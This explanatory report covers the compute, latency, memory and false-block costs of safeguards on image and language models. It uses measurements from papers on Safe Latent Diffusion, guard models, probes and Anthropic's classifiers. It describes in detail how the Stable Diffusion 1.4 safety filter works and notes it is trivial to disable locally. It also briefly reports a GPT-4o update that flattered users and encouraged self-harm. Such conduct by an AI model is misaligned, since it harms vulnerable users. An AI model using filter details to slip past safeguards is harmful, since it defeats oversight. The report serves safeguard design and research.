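# The Runtime Cost of AI Safeguards and Why Users Remove Them from Open Models

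## Where safeguards sit in a generative model and what downloading changes

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other media in response to a request, usually a written prompt. Developers add safeguards to keep these models from producing material such as sexual images or instructions for making weapons. Some safeguards, called runtime safeguards, run each time someone uses the model. They add delay, use memory and computing power, and sometimes block harmless requests. Developers build other safeguards into the model during training, and these need no extra step afterwards.

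A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and people reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The provider of a hosted model decides whether a runtime safeguard is worth the computation it adds, while whoever downloads an open-weight model makes that decision themselves.

### How models produce output

A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to get an output. It consists mostly of multiplication and usually runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many multiplications at once. The weights have to fit in the GPU's own memory for inference to run at a good speed.

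OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight language models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the file is about 65 gigabytes and the model can run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters and a file of about 14 gigabytes, and it can run with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. A safeguard that is itself a model takes up some of the same memory, which matters more on a home computer than in a data centre.

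A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage memory for language models, divides the process into prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, and decode, in which it produces each token and adds it to the text before starting the next. The software stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid repeating calculations, and this store grows in proportion to the length of the text. A long conversation therefore needs memory well beyond what the weights take up.

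Latency, the delay a user experiences, is usually measured for language models as the time to the first token and the time between one token and the next. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on moving that store of intermediate results to solid-state drives, uses both measures. A safeguard that has to clear the prompt before the model starts lengthens the wait for the first token, while one that checks every new token lengthens the time between tokens. If a safeguard needs the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the model has finished.

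Most image generators work by diffusion. The program starts from random noise. A neural network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate and repeats. It takes many small steps because removing all the noise at once is extremely hard, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022).

Those steps take a lot of computation because the same network runs again for each one. Earlier diffusion models usually needed 25 to 1,000 steps, according to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One such model took about five days to make 50,000 images on a single high-end GPU, or nearly nine seconds an image. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation by running the steps on a compressed version of the image and expanding the result to full size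 in one final pass. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, works this way. Some newer generators use a related technique, flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to image. Diffusion and flow matching both start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPSD-Erase*.

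At every step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program shifts the picture in the direction of the difference between the two. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, is also the basis of one kind of safeguard.

### Three positions for a safeguard

A safeguard can sit outside the generator, inside the generation process, or in the weights.

A filter sits outside the generator and inspects its inputs or outputs. A request filter scores the prompt before generation starts; OpenAI had one on its hosted image generator DALL·E by 2022. An output filter scores the finished text or picture and withholds it if the score is too high. Many filters of both types are guard models, separate models that only classify requests or outputs as allowed or not. The filter does not change the generator, which would produce the same output without it.

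Inside the generation process, a safeguard alters the output while it is taking shape. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, is an example for images. It starts from a written list of unwanted concepts, among them "violence", "nudity", "weapons" and "drug use". At each denoising step the network makes a third prediction, this time for the unwanted list, and the program steers away from it:

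ε̄ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

Here z is the current noisy picture, ε(z) is the network's noise estimate without a prompt, ε(z, p) is its estimate with the user's prompt p, and s is the guidance strength. Without the last term, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The safety term γ is a multiple of ε(z, S) − ε(z), where S is the list of unwanted content. The program sets γ to zero wherever the prompt is not moving the picture towards that content, so a harmless prompt should produce nearly the same picture as it would without the safety term. It can also keep γ at zero for the first few steps, so that the correction affects only the details and not the overall composition. The method needs no separate classifier or retraining.

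Developers can train safeguards into a model's weights in several ways. The earliest is to choose what data the model learns from. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data for its two gpt-oss models. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model, learned from a dataset without sexually explicit pictures, as *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. Later, once a model can already write, developers can train it to refuse certain requests, which OpenAI also did with both gpt-oss models.

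The remaining method, concept erasure, changes a finished model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, define it as the ability to "selectively prevent a model from generating specific concepts", which might be nudity, an object or an artist's style. The procedure in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) closely resembles the steering just described. A frozen copy of the original model computes a prediction that points away from the unwanted concept. Training then adjusts a second copy until it makes that prediction by itself whenever a prompt names the concept. The correction is then part of the weights, so generation needs no additional prediction.

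Zheng and colleagues instead group guidance with filters, as safety added outside the released weights, because the steering term is an instruction in the surrounding software and the network runs without it. Their division is more useful for determining who can remove a safeguard, since steering is no harder to leave out than a filter at the end, even though it changes how the image is generated.

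### The filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4

The safety filter released with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022 is a good example of an output filter because its code is public and short. Its developers did not document it, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operates.

The filter runs only after the picture is complete. It passes the picture through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers, and its training gives a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. The filter can therefore check how closely a picture matches an idea by comparing their embeddings.

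The filter stores 17 embeddings, each made from a word or short phrase such as "nude" or "explicit content". It compares each one with the picture's embedding using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. Each stored embedding has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity score exceeds its threshold, the filter treats the picture as unsafe.

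Three more embeddings represent what the code calls "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children. In the code of Hugging Face's *safety checker*, a match with one of these concepts doesn't block the picture by itself but adds 0.01 to its score on all 17 main concepts, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01.

The threshold for "nude", for example, is 0.19. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 to that concept is 0.005 below the threshold and reaches the user if it also stays under the other thresholds. If the same picture also matches a special care concept, its score rises by 0.01, which puts it 0.005 over the threshold, and the program sets every pixel to zero. The user gets a black image and a message suggesting a different prompt or seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Boykis received a black square for a harmless picture of dolphins, and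 reproduces this code in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*.

The procedure uses only the picture's position relative to 20 stored points. People chose the concepts and set the thresholds by hand. According to a comment in the code next to the adjustment value, raising it makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block benign images. The developers published the concepts' embeddings but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases and found that all 17 concern nudity or sex, so the filter does not test for violence.

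The filter is also stored separately from the generator. CompVis, the Munich research group that helped develop Stable Diffusion, lists the filter's files publicly in *stable-diffusion-v1-4 / safety_checker*. The filter has its own folder and its own weights, which take up 1.22 gigabytes at full precision or 608 megabytes at half precision. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added it to the code only three days before the public release.

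### What downloading changes

When a model runs on a provider's server, the provider's software calls the generator, passes the picture to the filter and returns either the picture or a black square. A user who gets the black square can write another prompt or complain, but can't access the picture it replaced.

On a private machine, the same user holds the generator's weights, the filter's weights and the script that runs them in sequence. The generator finishes before the filter starts and does not depend on it, so the filter is optional. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, Hugging Face contributor natolambert proposed text for the model's page stating that the model is intended to be used with the safety checker, but the software cannot enforce this.

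Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that external filters can be "very valuable to release" with an open-weight model, but are "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. Both claims seem right. A company that builds a product for schools on an open-weight model wants a filter and saves effort if one comes with the download. OpenAI had such users in mind when it warned that some developers would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around its hosted models. But a filter protects only if the person running the model wants to use it, so Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of research problems specific to open-weight models. Their point is about what users can do, and separate evidence is needed to establish how many users actually disable filters.

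A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up its filters and also its ability to watch for misuse, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and returned to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can share them. OpenAI acknowledged when it released gpt-oss-120b that it would be unable to add further protections or revoke access.

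People also value open-weight models for this lack of central control. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a system near the leading edge. Open-weight models can also be hosted. A company can download the weights and offer the model from its own servers, and customers then use it like any other hosted model. The hosting company decides whether to use a filter, even if another company trained the model.

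A user who downloads a model also gets the safeguards in its weights, because the model cannot run without those weights. However, Casper and colleagues warn that enough further training can undo any of these safeguards.

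## What safeguards cost in image generators

A runtime safeguard slows an image generator, uses memory and blocks some harmless content. Researchers usually report the time in seconds per image, from the prompt to the finished picture. The memory is the space the safeguard takes up on the graphics card, in gigabytes. False blocks are harmless requests that the safeguard refuses or harmless images that it hides.

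### A formula for the time

The time a diffusion model needs for an image made in n denoising steps is roughly

T(n) = T_fixed + n × T_step

T_fixed is the time the program spends on work it does once per image, such as encoding the prompt and expanding the compressed picture to full size at the end. T_step is the time for one denoising step. A filter on the prompt or on the finished image runs once, so it adds to T_fixed and takes as long whether the generator needs 4 steps or 50. Guidance acts at every step, so it adds to T_step, and the total time it adds grows with the number of steps, n.

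The formula gives an upper limit for Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the steering method described above. Ordinary guidance needs two predictions from the denoising network at each step, and SLD needs three. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a later method that can be added to SLD, reuses these three predictions to decide at each step how strongly to correct the picture. If one run of the network takes d seconds and the rest of the step takes almost nothing, T_step rises from 2d to 3d, and the slowdown is

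(T_fixed + 3nd) / (T_fixed + 2nd)

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) should make an image take at most about 50% longer to generate. Over 50 steps, the network runs 150 times instead of 100. Any fixed work per image brings the increase below 50%, because SLD leaves that work unchanged. A GPU with spare capacity can also process the three predictions for each step together in less time than three separate runs.

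SLD leaves its correction switched off for the first few steps. In Schramowski and colleagues' medium and strong settings, the program still needs the third prediction during those steps to build up a momentum term. Their weakest setting has no momentum, so a program could skip the third run during its 15-step warm-up. That would leave 135 runs in a 50-step image and lower the limit to 35%.

### Measured delays

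*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed four runtime safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests ran on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and generated 512×512 images one at a time, with 50 steps each.

| Safeguard | Seconds per image | Added seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – | – |
| AEGIS | 3.99 | 0.88 | 28% |
| SLD | 4.39 | 1.28 | 41% |
| SAFREE | 4.43 | 1.32 | 42% |
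| SAeUron | 11.60 | 8.49 | 273% |

SLD's 41% is a little under the limit, as expected from the formula. SLD added 1.28 seconds for 50 extra runs of the network, or about 26 milliseconds each. If the other 100 runs took equally long, they account for 2.56 of the original 3.11 seconds, and the remaining 0.55 seconds is fixed work. This split is only an estimate, because processing the predictions together could produce the same total.

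SAFREE removes the part of the prompt's embedding that points towards unwanted content, and also adjusts the generation process. SAeUron passes the network's internal activations through a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that separates them into individual features, and suppresses the unsafe ones. AEGIS corrects only certain attention heads, small components of the network that help turn the prompt's words into parts of the picture. Huang and colleagues found that about 10% of the heads carried nearly 70% of the unsafe content they traced, so correcting only those heads adds little computation.

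The slower methods did not give better protection. Huang and colleagues tested each one on prompts that describe a nude picture in innocent words. Their detector classified 98% of the images made without a safeguard as unsafe. The share was 70% with SAeUron, 55% with SLD at its strong setting, 44% with SAFREE and 3% with AEGIS. AEGIS had an advantage because Huang and colleagues had used prompts of this type to choose which heads it corrects. On a standard set of more explicit prompts, SAeUron did better than SLD, with 11% of its images unsafe compared with 24%. AEGIS had 2% and took about a third as long as SAeUron.

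Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, report a much larger slowdown for SLD, also using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and RTX 4090 cards. The unprotected model takes 0.58 seconds per image, while SLD at its strong setting takes 2.26 seconds, or 3.9 times as long. A third run of the network cannot explain the whole increase, because it would have to take nearly six times as long as either of the other two, although all three do the same calculation on different text.

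Another figure in the same table suggests that the test conditions differed. UCE, a form of concept erasure, adds no work at inference, so it should run as fast as the original model, but Jing and colleagues list it at 0.93 seconds, 60% slower. The runs may have used different software, numerical precision or numbers of steps. The main text gives no step count or batch size, so the cause is unclear. Even compared with UCE, SLD takes 2.4 times as long, well over the limit. The 41% that Huang and colleagues measured is the better estimate because it is consistent with the number of times the network runs.

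PromptSafe itself took 0.58 seconds, the same as the unprotected model. Before the first denoising step, it uses a small classifier to score the prompt once, then places a learned embedding in front of the prompt, at a strength that depends on the score. SafeGuider also works on the prompt, scoring it token by token and then refining its embedding, but took 6.25 seconds in the same table.

### Spending time only on suspicious prompts

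SLD makes its third prediction for every picture, even a harmless one. Some newer designs run a light check during generation and do heavier computation only if the check flags a possible problem.

*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) presents one such method, T2S2. The network's prediction at any step can be converted into a rough estimate of the finished picture. T2S2 uses CLIP to compare this estimate with a list of prohibited concepts, much as the Stable Diffusion filter does with the finished image. If the estimate is too close to a prohibited concept, the program makes a few small adjustments to the prompt's embedding and restarts from the same noise. This search covers at most the first 10 of 28 steps. It can repeat for several rounds, and the operator sets the maximum number of rounds and of adjustments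 in each round.

On a set of prompts designed to produce nudity, the median time rose from 1.91 seconds with one round of two adjustments to 7.06 seconds with up to ten rounds of three. On ordinary image captions, it stayed at about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds regardless of how many adjustments were allowed. The extra time on unsafe prompts improved protection. Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone produced detectable nudity for 73% of those prompts, compared with 20% when up to three rounds of three adjustments were allowed and 5% with up to five rounds of five.

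The median time on ordinary captions stays steady across budgets, but it includes the monitoring at every budget, so it doesn't show how much time the monitoring adds. The median would also barely change if a minority of harmless captions triggered the slow procedure by mistake, even though the users who wrote them would wait several seconds longer.

Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) timed each stage of *TIDIER*, a conditional safeguard against hateful images, including stereotypes prompted by combinations of harmless words. TIDIER first checks the prompt for slurs and known stereotypes and replaces them with neutral wording. Near the end of generation, it decodes a preview and checks that too. If the preview looks harmful, the program returns to an earlier step and continues from there with the repaired prompt. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues ran their timings on SDXL, a larger successor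 to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an A100 data-centre GPU and 50 steps.

| Condition | Seconds per image | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 16.06 | – |
| Prompt repair only | 16.07 | 0.06% |
| Preview checked, nothing found | 16.41 | 2.2% |
| Preview checked and image repaired | 28.02 | 74.5% |

Prompt repair has almost no effect on running time. The difference of 0.01 seconds is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.08 seconds. Image repair takes longer mainly because it repeats steps. The program checks the preview at step 46 and goes back to step 18, so it runs 46 steps and then another 32. That makes 78 steps, or 1.56 times the usual 50, compared with a measured slowdown of 1.74 times. Decoding the preview, scoring it and altering the picture probably account for most of the rest.

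An earlier check would waste fewer steps, but Kaippilly Mana and colleagues found that harmful and harmless pictures were hard to tell apart until late in the process. T2S2 can act within the first 10 steps, at least for nudity. The best time to check may therefore depend on the type of content the safeguard is meant to detect.

The average cost of a conditional design depends on how often it intervenes. If a share q of all prompts triggers a repair, TIDIER's average time on SDXL is

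16.41 + 11.61q seconds

When 1% of prompts trigger repair, generation takes 16.53 seconds on average, about 3% longer than without a safeguard. At 10%, it takes 17.57 seconds, or 9% longer. SLD, which is always on, slowed Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 41%. If an always-on method slowed SDXL by the same percentage, it would be faster on average than repairing only the prompts that need it only if more than half of all prompts needed repair.

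### Faster generators make fixed checks more noticeable

Developers can shorten generation by distillation, in which a student model learns to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. Wen, Ye and Liu (2026), in *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization*, reduced the image generator GLM-Image from 50 steps to 4. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.5, but the time per image by a factor of only 3.34, from 5.818 to 1.742 seconds.

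Fixed work explains the difference. If a step takes equally long in both versions, the two measurements give T_step = (5.818 − 1.742) / 46, or about 0.089 seconds, and T_fixed is about 1.39 seconds. GLM-Image has a lot of fixed work because a separate model first makes a rough plan of the picture. This fixed work takes about 24% of the total time in the 50-step version and about 80% in the 4-step version.

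A safety check adds to this fixed part. TIDIER's preview check took 0.35 seconds on SDXL. For both versions of GLM-Image, the table below compares adding a check of that length with running the network a third time at every step, assuming each step normally runs it twice.

| Safeguard | 50 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.82 s | 1.74 s |
| One check of 0.35 s | 6.17 s (+6%) | 2.09 s (+20%) |
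| Third run at every step | 8.03 s (+38%) | 1.92 s (+10%) |

Only the first row is measured. The check takes 0.35 seconds in both versions, but its time relative to generation more than triples in the four-step version. Guidance takes much less time there because there are fewer steps to guide. A third run takes over six times as long as the check at 50 steps, but half as long as the check at 4 steps.

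Real figures would vary, partly because the 0.35 seconds comes from a different model and GPU and includes decoding a preview, which a filter on the finished image doesn't need. The student model might also run its network only once per step, without ordinary guidance. SLD would then add two runs per step instead of one, or about 0.34 seconds over four steps, and the two safeguards would add almost the same amount of time. The check's growing share of the total does not depend on whether the student model uses guidance, because it follows from the two measured times.

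### Memory

The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.22-gigabyte filter for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up about 5% of it, or 2.5% at half precision. On a cheaper card with 8 gigabytes, the filter takes up about 15%, or 8% at half precision.

These percentages matter only when the generator, the filter and the working data don't all fit in the graphics card's memory. The user then has to make smaller pictures or move parts of the program between the card and the computer's main memory, which is slow.

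Distillation doesn't save memory here. Wen and colleagues report that the original and distilled versions of GLM-Image both need 40 gigabytes, because the distilled model has as many weights as the original and only uses them fewer times. After distillation, a filter therefore takes up the same share of memory but a larger share of the running time.

Safeguards without a separate classifier can also need extra memory. SLD loads no extra weights, but it processes three predictions together instead of two, which takes more memory. TIDIER raises peak memory use because it decodes a preview and reads the network's attention maps. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues reduced the peak by splitting some of this work into smaller pieces.

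### Harmless pictures lost

Rando and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion filter blocked 8 of 15 images for one harmless prompt. This shows that the filter can fail badly on an innocent request, but it does not establish a general error rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and a single prompt cannot represent what people usually ask for. Fifteen images are also too few for a precise estimate even for that prompt, and the true share of images blocked could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four fifths.

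A false block also wastes time, because the filter hides the picture only after the generator has finished making it. If the filter blocks a share f of harmless images, the average time for each picture the user sees is T(n) / (1 − f). At 8 in 15, the user waits more than twice as long per visible picture. At 1 in 100, the wait grows by about 1%, which few people would notice. The delay is uneven, since someone whose subject resembles a blocked concept may lose picture after picture while most users lose none.

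Safeguards that steer image generation can change harmless pictures, though they don't hide them. In a test by Jing and colleagues, PromptSafe's classifier misjudged 7% of harmless prompts, and such prompts receive an unnecessary correction. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues counted how often each method unnecessarily censored 200 harmless prompts that mention identity groups, such as a religion or ethnicity. The rate was 26% for SLD, 29% for SAFREE and 11% to 12% for TIDIER's main prompt-repair versions. A language model told to rewrite the prompts had the highest rate, 82%, mostly because it deleted the identity.

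Schramowski and colleagues had found a more favourable result for SLD. In their user study, about 60% of judgements rated its pictures as good as or better than the unprotected model's, both in quality and in how well they matched the prompt. The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of prompts. The user study used a general set, most of which had little to do with SLD's list of unwanted concepts, while the identity prompts were chosen because safeguards tend to confuse them with hateful ones.

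## What safeguards cost in language models

Most chat programs display an answer while the language model is still writing it, so a guard model can check the beginning while the main model writes the rest. This takes extra computation but hardly lengthens the user's wait. A guard may therefore add a lot of computation but little delay, or the reverse.

### Delay and computation

*SentGuard* (2026) compares three ways of running the same guard model. The test splits each answer into chunks of about 10 tokens, so a typical answer has 16 chunks. One check takes 36 milliseconds.

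If the guard checks only the finished answer, it runs once and adds 36 milliseconds, but the program has to hold back the whole answer or show the user unchecked text. If the main model instead pauses for a check after each of the 16 chunks, the delay is 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds.

The remaining option is to let the main model write the next chunk while the guard checks the previous one. Below about 278 tokens per second, a 10-token chunk takes longer to write than to check, so only the check on the last chunk adds delay. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds to write, and the guard falls about 5 milliseconds further behind with each one. The total delay is 102.5 milliseconds, less than a fifth of what it would be if the main model waited for each check. These figures are estimates from replaying saved answers at simulated speeds.

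Running the guard alongside the main model does not save computation, because the guard makes 16 calls whether or not the main model waits for it. Checking only the finished answer takes one call.

Whether a guard can keep up with the main model also depends on that model's size. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this by dividing the guard's time per decision by the main model's time per token. Llama 3 takes 9.8 milliseconds per token in its 8-billion-parameter version and 99.2 milliseconds in its 70-billion-parameter version. A guard that takes 20 milliseconds per decision would easily keep up with the larger version, but would need about twice the smaller version's time per token. Models small enough for a home computer therefore leave a guard less time to decide.

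Qwen3Guard is a family of open-weight guard models with two versions, generative and streaming. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the generative version checks an answer once it is complete. The streaming version receives the prompt at the same time as the main model, then labels each new token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

*ADTGuard* (2026) reports that checking every token made Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, take 12.4% longer to process a 1,000-token prompt and write a 1,024-token answer. The total time rose by about 2.4 seconds, from 19.32 to 21.71. That adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, which nobody would notice while reading.

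### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published overhead figures for several versions of its guard system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what Claude may and may not explain about subjects such as chemical weapons. They used language models to turn the rules into training examples, then trained two guard models on them. One checks the prompt, and the other updates its score of the answer at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

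The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with copies of the same model, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It added 23.7% to the computation for each request. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals.

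The 23.7% is an estimate of computing cost, not a measured delay. Sharma and colleagues applied a cost per input token and per output token to a sample of real requests, and assumed an efficient implementation. The 0.38 points are for a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. A constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gave the improved method more opportunities to block something harmless, and its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

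*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two guards with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This helps because some harmful answers look innocent without the prompt. However, the new classifier ran a model the size of Haiku on the whole exchange, while the earlier system had used a smaller model for the answer, so it needed 50% more compute than the two earlier guards.

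The researchers then built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. With newer models and a more efficient pipeline, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues reported the relative costs and refusal rates of the four systems in the table. The middle column multiplies each relative cost by 23.7%, on the assumption that the earlier guards cost what Sharma and colleagues estimated.

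| System | Cost relative to the earlier guards | Approximate addition to the main model's cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The last estimate agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. The 1% estimate is lower than the nearly 5% of inference costs that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for some models.

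Refusals and compute did not fall together. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05% in the final one. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older two-guard design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The thresholds are a more likely cause. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues allowed the guards to refuse up to 0.5% more of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and up to 5% of its single questions. Cunningham and colleagues later limited the two-guard system to refusing 0.1% of WildChat. Raising any guard's threshold reduces refusals, but the guard then misses more harmful content.

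In about 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, people found one serious vulnerability in the system that used less compute, a lower rate per attempt than for any of the other three systems.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges reaches the large one, the average cost of a cascade is

C = c₁ + f × c₂

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the small classifier cost about one third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the large classifier as one unit,

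C = 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.433

The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of the cascade's 0.433 units of compute, or 77%. Running the large classifier on everything would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade.

The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving. Replacing the old exchange classifier with the updated large classifier had already cut compute by a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a factor of 1.8. This is less than the 2.3 from the formula, but "one third" and "3" are both rounded, and small changes in them could account for the difference.

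The small classifier in a cascade can be fairly inaccurate because a wrong flag leads to a second check by the large classifier rather than a refusal. It can therefore flag far more traffic than would be acceptable to refuse. But a harmful exchange that it fails to flag never reaches the large classifier.

Under this formula, the system would still use a third of a unit of compute even if the small classifier escalated nothing, because it runs on every exchange. To save much more, Anthropic needed a screen that used less compute.

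### Why probes cost almost nothing

A separate guard model has to process the text from scratch, while a probe reuses the activations, the intermediate numbers that the main model has already calculated to write its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, using 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so for each token it needs

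2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations

For each token, a guard with 4 billion parameters performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8 billion operations, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe performs. By the same rule, the main model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so the guard adds about 15% to the computation and the probe adds 0.0007%.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens. During generation they use a moving average that stores only one number between tokens, which adds almost no memory or computation.

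The final Anthropic system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier, whose score it averages with the probe's. With the probe's cost close to zero, the formula gives

C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

That is 7.9 times less than the earlier cascade's 0.433 units, and matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The larger classifier accounts for nearly all the remaining compute.

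Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested an option between a probe and a separate guard in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They retrained only the last layer of a copy of the main model and reused the computation from all the earlier layers. They put the extra computation at 4.25% of the main model's, compared with 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a large separate guard. The 4.25% and 0.1% figures are illustrative, because the real ones would reveal details of Anthropic's models. The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than the large separate guard, while the best probes performed about as well as a guard with 2% of the main model's computation. When checking answers, a probe or retrained layer can also produce a score while the main model is choosing its next token, whereas a separate guard has to run at least once after the token appears.

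Google DeepMind has had similar results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini model instructed to do the same job, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

They also built a cascade that uses the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this corresponds to sending Gemini about 2% of prompts. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini.

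Probes take resources to train as well as to run. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and that training on long prompts raised the training cost more than tenfold. They designed new types of probe that avoid most of that expense. Each probe is also trained on one model's activations, so a developer cannot simply move it to another model.

### Guard models compared

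Anthropic's classifiers protect its own models, and other companies cannot install them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that developers can use. Some are specialised guard models, and the others are general language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful.

For their main prompt test, Waibl and colleagues assembled 1,100 clearly harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 clearly harmless ones. They ran the test five times to measure accuracy, and timed the systems separately, one prompt at a time. They ran some of the guards themselves on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and reached the others over the internet from a single server in the United States. The table shows selected results, with prices per 1,000 prompts.

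| System | Type | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Specialised | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 | $0.39 |
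| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best specialised guards detect about as much as the best general models and answer faster. Qwen3Guard-8B took less than 250 milliseconds, while gpt-oss-120b took 724 milliseconds to judge a prompt and 760 to judge an answer. By median time, specialised guards were about five times faster than general models. Part of that gap arises because some guards ran on the researchers' own GPU, so their timings include no network time. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times faster.

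Speed is no guide to quality. ShieldGemma 2B was the fastest system and missed more than four fifths of the harmful prompts.

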